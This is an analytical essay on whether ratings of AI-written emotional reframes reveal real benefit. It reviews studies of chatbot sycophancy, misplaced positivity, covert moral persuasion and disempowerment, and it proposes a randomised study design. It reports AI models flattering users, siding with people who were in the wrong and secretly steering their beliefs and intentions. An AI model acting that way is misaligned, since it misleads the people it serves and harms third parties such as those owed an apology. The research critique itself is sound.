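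The philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives a reason to take that discomfort seriously even if it harms nobody's health. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), she argues that whether anger is useful and whether it is fitting are separate questions. Anger is fitting when someone has done wrong, much as fear is fitting when there is real danger. A person can lose her job or her sleep over anger that is fitting. Telling her that anger will get her nowhere may be good advice, but it doesn't show that she is mistaken to be angry. Srinivasan adds that victims of injustice often suffer the most for being angry. They then have to choose between responding properly to the wrong and looking after themselves, which she regards as a further injustice.

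Srinivasan's point applies even to a reappraisal with no bad consequences, whereas the harms that Ford and Troy list are all consequences. Suppose a reframe persuades a woman that her colleague forgot to credit her, when he actually stole her work. She feels better and loses nothing she could have won back, but she is now wrong about how he treated her.

Relief can still be reasonable when distress is warranted, because nobody has to feel every justified emotion at full strength all day. A widow's grief is still justified at three in the morning, but she needs to sleep. Calm can also help people pursue a grievance, and the nurse will probably write a better complaint after she has rested. A person who asks for help with her anger may know that it is justified and still want a few hours without it.

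Both sides can be right, because a reframe can bring relief in different ways. "Maybe he forgot" changes the woman's judgement that her colleague wronged her. "In a year you'll have other work to show for yourself" makes the wrong less threatening without changing that judgement, and viewing the episode from a distance can also leave the judgement in place. Srinivasan's argument counts against the first kind of relief, unless there is some evidence that the colleague did forget, but hardly counts against the others. Studies that measure only how far anger falls, such as Li and Shih's experiment with angry employees, don't distinguish between these kinds of relief.

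### Misplaced cheerfulness in replies to Reddit posts

A model can also fail someone by being too cheerful about a situation that calls for sadness. For *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) collected 745 Reddit posts. They classed 379 posts from forums on stress and grief as severe concerns, and 366 from two advice forums as mild ones. They paired each post with its top-ranked human reply and with a language model's reply, for a total of 1,490 exchanges. The model was apparently Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a small open model from late 2024.

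Two trained annotators labelled each reply without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They looked for three kinds of misguided positivity, and a reply could show more than one:

- Dismissive replies brush the concern aside, as when someone overwhelmed by homework hears "Stop overthinking".
- Minimizing replies play the feeling down with generic advice, such as telling a burned-out student to drink more water.
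- Unrealistic replies promise too much. One told a person who had failed a test three times that self-belief would make everything "magically work out".

For severe concerns, the annotators found 15.4 per cent of the model's replies dismissive and 33.0 per cent minimizing, compared with 7.0 and 26.8 per cent of the human replies. For mild concerns, however, they found 19.4 per cent of the model's replies minimizing, compared with 56.8 per cent of the human ones. Unrealistic replies were rare in the figures the paper gives.

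The paper also says the model produced faultless replies less often than people did for both kinds of concern. Its own numbers contradict this. It reports that 20.0 per cent of the model's replies to severe posts were faultless, but at most 48.9 per cent had any of the three faults, so at least 51 per cent had none. It also reports that 64.2 per cent of human replies to mild posts were faultless, which can't be right if 56.8 per cent were minimizing.

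The percentages make sense if they were attached to the wrong groups. The table is a reconstruction, using the arrangement that best fits the other figures. One of its values, 64.16 per cent for human replies to severe posts, also appears in an appendix to the paper.

| Replies with none of the three faults | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Severe concerns, as the text reports | 20.0% | 76.1% |
| Severe concerns, reconstructed | 51.0% | 64.2% |
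| Mild concerns, as the text reports | 51.0% | 64.2% |
| Mild concerns, reconstructed | 76.1% | 20.0% |

On this reading, the model was somewhat worse than people at answering grief and anxiety, and much better at answering everyday troubles. The annotators' preferences point the same way. They also judged which reply brought more emotional relief, and chose the model's for 65.8 per cent of the mild posts and the human's for 50.1 per cent of the severe ones. (The shares reported for severe posts add up to only 84 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong too.)

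The human replies to mild posts may not have been as bad as they look. People on an advice forum usually want advice, and a short practical tip can easily seem generic to an annotator. Annotators also had instructions to value emotional support over solutions when judging relief.

The result for severe posts matters more here, but it is less certain. The two annotators agreed very well about misguided positivity in the mild posts (an average kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly in the severe ones (0.31). So even trained readers often disagree about whether a hopeful sentence to a grieving person is kind or dismissive. The people who wrote the posts could have said how the responses felt to them, but nobody asked them.

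Almajed and ALdayel also trained Llama 3.2 and a small Mistral model on either 1,047 replies with strong emotional reactions or 1,047 with weak ones. The models trained on strong reactions minimized people's feelings more, in up to 62.1 per cent of replies, though one might expect the opposite. Models can apparently learn warm phrases easily without learning the attention that should go with them. However, a program assigned these labels, and it was only moderately accurate when the researchers tested it against the human annotations (an F1 score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

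### An underpaid worker and the word "growth"

An invented case shows these problems together. Lena, a junior animator, is contracted to work 160 hours a month for €2,600, but since spring she has worked about 220 hours a month with no extra pay, which lowers her hourly wage from €16.25 to about €11.80. One night she types into a reframing tool: "I'm shattered and I resent my boss. Everyone else copes. I'm probably just not tough enough." The tool replies: "This demanding time is a chance to grow. Every late night builds skills that will shape your career."

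That could be a good reframe or a bad one, and nothing Lena typed settles which.

| What the tool would need to know | "Growth" may help if | "Growth" may harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | She agreed to the hours and gets time off for them | The studio expects them and doesn't pay |
| Duration | The film is finished in three weeks | Nobody has mentioned an end |
| Learning | Senior animators are teaching her | She does the same routine corrections at midnight |
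| Control | She has asked for changes and can't leave yet | Colleagues have refused overtime without trouble |
| Health | She is tired | She has fallen asleep at the wheel |
| What she wants tonight | To stop brooding and sleep | To decide whether to complain |

The rows can conflict. Suppose the studio doesn't pay for the hours and Lena can't leave because her residence permit depends on the job. Research on controllability would then support reappraisal, and she has good reason to want relief. But it would still be false to describe the studio's treatment of her as "growth". She needs a reframe that makes the situation easier to bear without excusing her employer.

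One reappraisal might be, "Sixty unpaid hours a month would exhaust anyone, so being shattered says very little about how tough you are." This changes Lena's appraisal of who is responsible, just as Carol helped Andy see his breakup differently. It should relieve her shame, but it probably won't reduce her resentment and may even increase it, so her total distress might hardly fall. If the studio is exploiting her, that is a better outcome than contentment.

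To write that reply, the tool has to know about the sixty hours. It could find out by asking how long she works and whether the studio pays for it. On Mental Health America's website, adding a question about the situation raised helpfulness slightly, so asking needn't put people off. Other facts are harder to get, because Lena doesn't know whether the law entitles her to overtime pay, and "everyone else copes" is a guess about colleagues who may feel the same way she does. When facts are missing, the reply can be conditional. If the long weeks end soon and she is learning from them, they may be worth it. If they are unpaid and have no end, her resentment is a reasonable response to how the studio treats her.

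## What a favourable rating cannot detect

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 400 people who are unhappy at work to describe the problem, and a model writes each of them a reappraisal. Half, chosen at random, get a text that favours staying, such as "You know this place and people trust you, so you're well placed to change what bothers you." The other half get one that favours leaving, such as "You've given this job a fair try, and being unhappy in it tells you what to look for in the next one." Both groups rate their texts 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. Afterwards, 30 per cent of the first group intend to leave their job, compared with 55 per cent of the second.

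That 25-point difference means that for at least one person in four, the answer to "Should I leave?" depended on which text a coin toss assigned them. The ratings do not show this influence, so anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the two texts had worked equally well.

A little notation separates the two comparisons. Let R(stay) be the rating a person would give after reading the text that favours staying, and R(leave) the rating the same person would give after reading the other one. Let Y be 1 if the person then intends to leave and 0 if not. E means the average over everyone in the study. Each person reads only one text, but because a coin assigned the texts, the two groups' averages estimate

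$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{leave})] - \mathbb{E}[R(\text{stay})] = 4.2 - 4.2 = 0$$

$$\Delta_Y = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{leave})] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{stay})] = 0.55 - 0.30 = 0.25$$

A difference in how people receive the texts can't be used to work out a difference in what they go on to intend, or vice versa. When researchers compare helpfulness ratings for GPT-4's reframes and human ones, they estimate a version of the difference in reception. This is a sound way to find out which texts people like, but it doesn't estimate how the texts affect anyone's beliefs or actions.

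The second quantity is also limited, because without a group that reads nothing, it can't show which text changed people's intentions. If 40 per cent of such a group intended to leave, the text that favoured staying lowered the figure by 10 points and the other text raised it by 15. If 30 per cent did, the text that favoured staying had no net effect.

A difference of 25 points does not prove steering either. Some of the people who account for it may still agree with their text after considering the other side, while others went along with it because it was kind. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask people what they think after reflecting, and whether they still endorse the view once they know how the text was produced.

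### Opposite arguments, similar ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real experiment close to the invented one. Fifty-three young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral invented acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that avoided the subject of morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5.

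Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Participants still found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

The experiment has a weakness because it didn't randomly assign the chatbot's direction, which depended on the first rating. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which looks like persuasion in both directions. The ratings for the neutral chatbot hardly changed, but they started at an average of 5.40, where movement from above and below can cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but they infer this from the similar ratings, which is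 weaker evidence than asking them. No participant had a personal stake in the case of the manager's relative.

The evidence is mixed on whether people weigh the reasons they read. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. Both results can be true, because someone may trust advice that comes without an argument and still reject an argument she can see is poor. Reframes usually contain an argument, so a reader can reject a poor one, unless it rests on a claim about somebody's motives that she can't check.

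### Higher marks for the reply that takes one's side

In other experiments the ratings do differ, and they favour the text many people would call worse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the model. According to the instructions in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version treated the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the reverse.

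| Measure (1–7) | Agreeing version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 1.03 higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 0.49 lower |
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for such questions | 0.61 higher |

People also trusted the agreeing version more. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval.

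If the participants had behaved badly, they gave higher ratings to the reply that did more harm. In two companion experiments, people imagined themselves in situations taken from Reddit, where commenters had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live conversations, however, participants brought their own conflicts, and nobody knew who was right. Someone who had done nothing wrong may have left the disapproving chatbot with undeserved guilt.

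Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version either, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 1.03 points, like the 25 points in the job example, are therefore the difference between the two versions' effects, and they can't show how far either version moved people from where they would otherwise have been. The researchers did check that the agreeing version was realistic, in that it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. They also gave eleven models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom commenters had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases.

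One of the companion experiments separates approval from influence in another way. It had 801 participants, who read a reply that they believed came from either an AI or a person. They rated the quality of the supposed AI's replies 0.64 points lower, which is the familiar AI label effect. The label made no significant difference to how far an agreeing reply convinced them that they were in the right, or to how far it reduced their willingness to make amends. People can evidently mark a text down because a machine wrote it and be moved by it anyway, so low ratings are no guarantee of resistance. (A small protective effect of the label could still have escaped an experiment of this size.)

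This applies to some reframes more than others. Agreement often strengthens a person's existing reading of events, while a reframe is supposed to change it. The two overlap when people blame themselves. If someone writes that he thinks he did something wrong, a model that answers "You did what is right for you" has given him a new appraisal of his responsibility. Whether that is a good reappraisal or flattery depends on what he did, but the rating will probably be high either way. A reframe that asks an angry person to consider her own part in a quarrel is more like the disapproving version. She may rate it poorly even if it is accurate and she later acts on it.

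### Following advice without lasting benefit

People can also rate a conversation favourably without benefiting from it over time. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants talked for 20 minutes to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal matter concerning health, work or relationships, with the model given one of eight sets of instructions. A comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of all participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

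By then, 75.6 per cent of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent had followed the suggestions from their conversations. Among people whose problems ranked as most severe, 62 per cent acted on the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies (by 0.09, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.15). At the second survey the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero. The early gap doesn't necessarily mean that the advice hurt anyone, since a chat about gardening may lift a person's mood more than 20 minutes on a failing marriage. But if the advice had a lasting benefit beyond that of any friendly conversation, this trial should have detected it unless it was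 small.

The most useful result for judging reframes comes from the second survey, which asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who reported following it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the difference was about the same in the hobby group. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or people who act on suggestions may also be readier to say that things have improved. Either way, the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice about personal problems was any good.

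Advice is less like reappraisal than Cheng and colleagues' conversations are, because it mainly addresses what to do. The participants in the advice trial came from the general population and weren't necessarily upset, and no group went without a conversation, so the trial can't estimate how much a reframe helps. It does show that when people act on a text and sincerely report weeks later that it helped, a comparison group is still needed to tell whether it did.

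### Thumbs up in ordinary use

Experiments cover a few situations chosen by researchers. The largest source on everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About 60 per cent of the conversations used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The lead author is Mrinank Sharma, not the Ashish Sharma of the website studies.)

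The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so another Claude model mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations. It found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. The distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which is also a common subject of reappraisals.

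To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when the user had acted, or made a value judgment, in a way they seemed to disown. In the larger sample, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes returned with remarks like "it wasn't me".

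The low approval after regret is almost guaranteed, since the researchers recognised many of these cases by people's expressions of regret. The high approval from people who had taken on a false belief is more informative. They didn't know that anything was wrong, so they had no reason to complain.

These findings are correlations. Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, a click covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who want validation may both prompt the model to give it and rate it favourably. In many of the severe cases, users described vast conspiracies over dozens of exchanges, which is very different from asking for a reframe of a bad day at work. The conversations about partners and relatives are the most similar to such a request.

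Ratings would matter more if they were used to train the next model. Developers often train with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested one on 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies. When they used it to select the highest-scoring reply from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed, which suggests that using a preference model doesn't necessarily increase such replies, though this one did little to reduce them.

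### What a score on the day leaves out

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, calls for follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, and for tests of whether repeated use increases regret, entrenches beliefs or deepens reliance. For reframes, a score given on the same day leaves out at least five things.

A favourable rating can't show whether a reappraisal is accurate about the situation. If the text claims to explain why a recipient's sister didn't call, the recipient can't check that claim, and neither can an expert who marks the text against a set of principles. Researchers could recruit both people in a quarrel, ask each for an account, and compare the reappraisal written for one with the account given by the other. The sister's account would be partial too, but it would at least show when a reappraisal had attributed a motive to her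 that she denies.

A favourable rating also cannot show whether someone will keep endorsing a reappraisal, because people readily approve of a text on first reading. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), an AI wrote up people's political opinions, and they accepted the texts as reflecting their views although they objected to many of the distortions that AI introduces. In a follow-up, writers edited only 23.1 per cent of paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version to their own 57.8 per cent of the time. Warnings that AI can make an opinion sound more extreme had no reliable effect on either figure. Immediate agreement is therefore weak evidence that a reappraisal matches what someone thinks, even after a general warning about AI.

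Few studies follow people for long enough to show whether relief lasts. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the lack of a significant long-term effect may partly reflect a shortage of data. Lasting relief does seem possible. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses a single session to help people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. Distress was lower a week later and had fallen a little further after a month. But the study can't separate the effect of the reappraisal from the effects of telling someone about the breakup, spending time thinking about it, or expecting to feel better. The drop in distress also doesn't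 show that people came to agree with the chatbot, since they could feel better without doing so.

Ratings also don't measure how well people can later reframe their thoughts unaided. People may even rate a polished reframe more highly because it leaves them nothing to work out. Sharma's eight-week trial found no noticeable loss of skill, but it relied on participants' own reports and didn't test them with a task.

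Reliance is hard to detect from a rating because people who find a tool useful and people who can't do without it will both rate it highly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in two experiments that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. According to the paper's full title, this shift happens even when people didn't initially choose the AI, although its support is no better in that case. Participants made the next choice straight after the conversation, so the researchers added a month of daily use to check whether the change lasts. Someone who turns to a chatbot more often isn't necessarily worse off, particularly if she had nobody to talk to, so a researcher needs to know what the chatbot replaced.

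Finally, the other people involved do not rate the reappraisal. In Cheng and colleagues' study, part of the harm from a flattering reply fell on whoever was waiting for an apology. A reframe that persuades a man that his flatmates are oversensitive could harm them in the same way, even if he feels better and rates it five out of five. Effects on relationships may also build up slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main result, randomly assigned people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all, and had the AI groups complete twelve sessions. This provided the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, and allowed the study to detect a change that a single conversation could not have revealed.

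### Who can judge relief

A good argument for ratings is that people are often the best judges of their own relief. Suppose that Ines, the teacher who received the angry email, reads a reframe at eleven at night and reports that the knot in her stomach has gone. No psychologist can correct her on that. She has to teach in the morning, so relief may also be all she wanted, even if her distress was warranted. Researchers who dismiss her answer because she didn't weigh the alternatives replace her standards with their own, even though they mean to defend her judgement.

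The reply is right about relief but about little else. Ines knows that she feels better, but she is less able to tell whether the reframe caused it, as the people who followed advice about their hobbies show. She also can't say tonight what she will think on Thursday, after the head teacher has told her what the boy said. "Helpful" is vague, so it would be better to ask her separately how she feels, believe her answer, and compare it with the answers of people who read nothing.

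Ines is still the natural person to ask about the rest, but later and with more information. A good study can show her what she couldn't have seen that night, including the reframe she might have received instead, and let her judge again. It doesn't need an expert to decide whether she should have accepted the original reframe.

### A study that could separate empowering from steering

Such a study could use four groups, with people assigned at random:

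- One group reads a reframe of their own situation that leans one way, for instance towards staying in a job.
- A second group reads one that leans the other way, written by the same model with equal care.
- A third group describes the situation and then spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.
- A fourth group writes its own reframe with the help of neutral questions.

The third group provides the comparison that the website studies lacked, and the fourth shows whether the model adds anything beyond a few minutes of structured thought.

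Researchers have run parts of this design in neighbouring fields, with differing results. In a trial by Soh and colleagues, people reflected on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in a survey. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) later analysed the conversations in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people either wrote three personal goals or retyped goals that a model had drafted from their reflections. The paper's subtitle reports that the model's goals undermined motivation. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a written questionnaire and a control group and found, as its title says,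 that the AI helped. That chatbot worked out the goals with the person, which may explain some of the difference.

The measurements would run over about six weeks.

| Time | What participants do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | List what matters to them in a job and how far theirs provides it | Their own standards |
| Day 1 | Rate the text and their distress, then state how they see the situation and what they intend | Reception, relief and influence |
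| Week 2, first part | State their view and intention again, and what they have done since | Whether the influence lasted |
| Week 2, second part | Learn that chance chose the direction, read both reframes, and answer again | Endorsement after disclosure |
| Week 6 | Reappraise a new upsetting event with no tool at hand | Unaided skill |

Researchers can use the list from before the assignment to test whether a reframe helped people judge "by their own standards". Suppose half the participants have a job that falls short of their own priorities and half have one that largely meets them. The table continues the example from the start, with invented percentages of people who intend to leave.

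| Group | Job falls short | Job meets priorities | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reframe | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Reframe favours staying | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Reframe favours leaving | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| Reframe that helps people judge | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The two slanted texts move everybody by the same amount, whether or not the job suits them, and the gap between the two kinds of people stays at 20 points. That is the pattern one would expect from steering. The text in the last row leaves the overall figure at 40 per cent, so a study that looked only at averages would conclude that it did nothing. In fact it doubles the gap, because more people with an unsuitable job now want to leave and more people with a suitable one want to stay. (Reflection can also change a person's priorities, so researchers should ask for the list again at the end.)

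The disclosure in week two is a stricter test than a general warning because it concerns this particular text and comes with the alternative. Cheng and colleagues told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's stance at random, but only after they had taken all their measurements. Questioning participants again at that point could have shown how many changed their minds.

After the disclosure, all the groups have read the same two texts. If the people who first read opposite reframes now give similar answers, the earlier difference disappeared once they had considered both. If they still differ by 15 points, people with much the same information hold different views because of which reframe they were randomly assigned two weeks earlier, however sincerely they endorse those views. Innocent explanations also need to be checked. Someone who leaned towards leaving may have looked at vacancies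 and found a good one, so the survey asks what people did in the meantime. Others may find the choice so evenly balanced that they could be content either way. Some will also reject a good reframe because they are annoyed at being tricked. The group that reads both texts for the first time in week two provides a comparison, showing what people conclude when they haven't spent two weeks with only one of them.

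The questions should not press people either. Nepal and colleagues read the conversations from the career trial and found that the chatbot asked again when people hesitated over a decision, whereas the survey included each question only once. The people the chatbot pressed most ended up the most doubtful. It probably pressed hesitant people more, so the pressing may not have caused their doubt. Asking each question once and accepting "I don't know" would still be sensible.

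For the task in week six, coders who don't know which group a person was in should score whether the new interpretation fits the facts and considers alternatives. They shouldn't give points for cheerfulness, and an interpretation such as "I was right to be upset" should be able to earn full marks. The event should be of a different kind from the first one, so that people aren't rewarded for copying a formula.

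A study like this is large but feasible. About 385 people per group must finish for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent in people's intentions. The same number would be enough to detect a doubling of the gap in the table. If 30 per cent drop out, as happened within two weeks in *Optimized but Unowned*, the four groups need about 2,200 people in total at the start, slightly fewer than Luettgau and colleagues recruited.

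The ethical problem is harder than the practical one. The study withholds the truth for two weeks, and in that time someone might resign because of a coin toss. Jobs make a clear example but are a poor subject for a first experiment. Researchers could begin with easily reversed choices, such as whether to raise a small grievance with a friend, and tell participants at the outset that each will see one of several possible perspectives. That warning may weaken the influence they want to measure, but it would also make the study more like a responsible service, which would tell its users the same thing.
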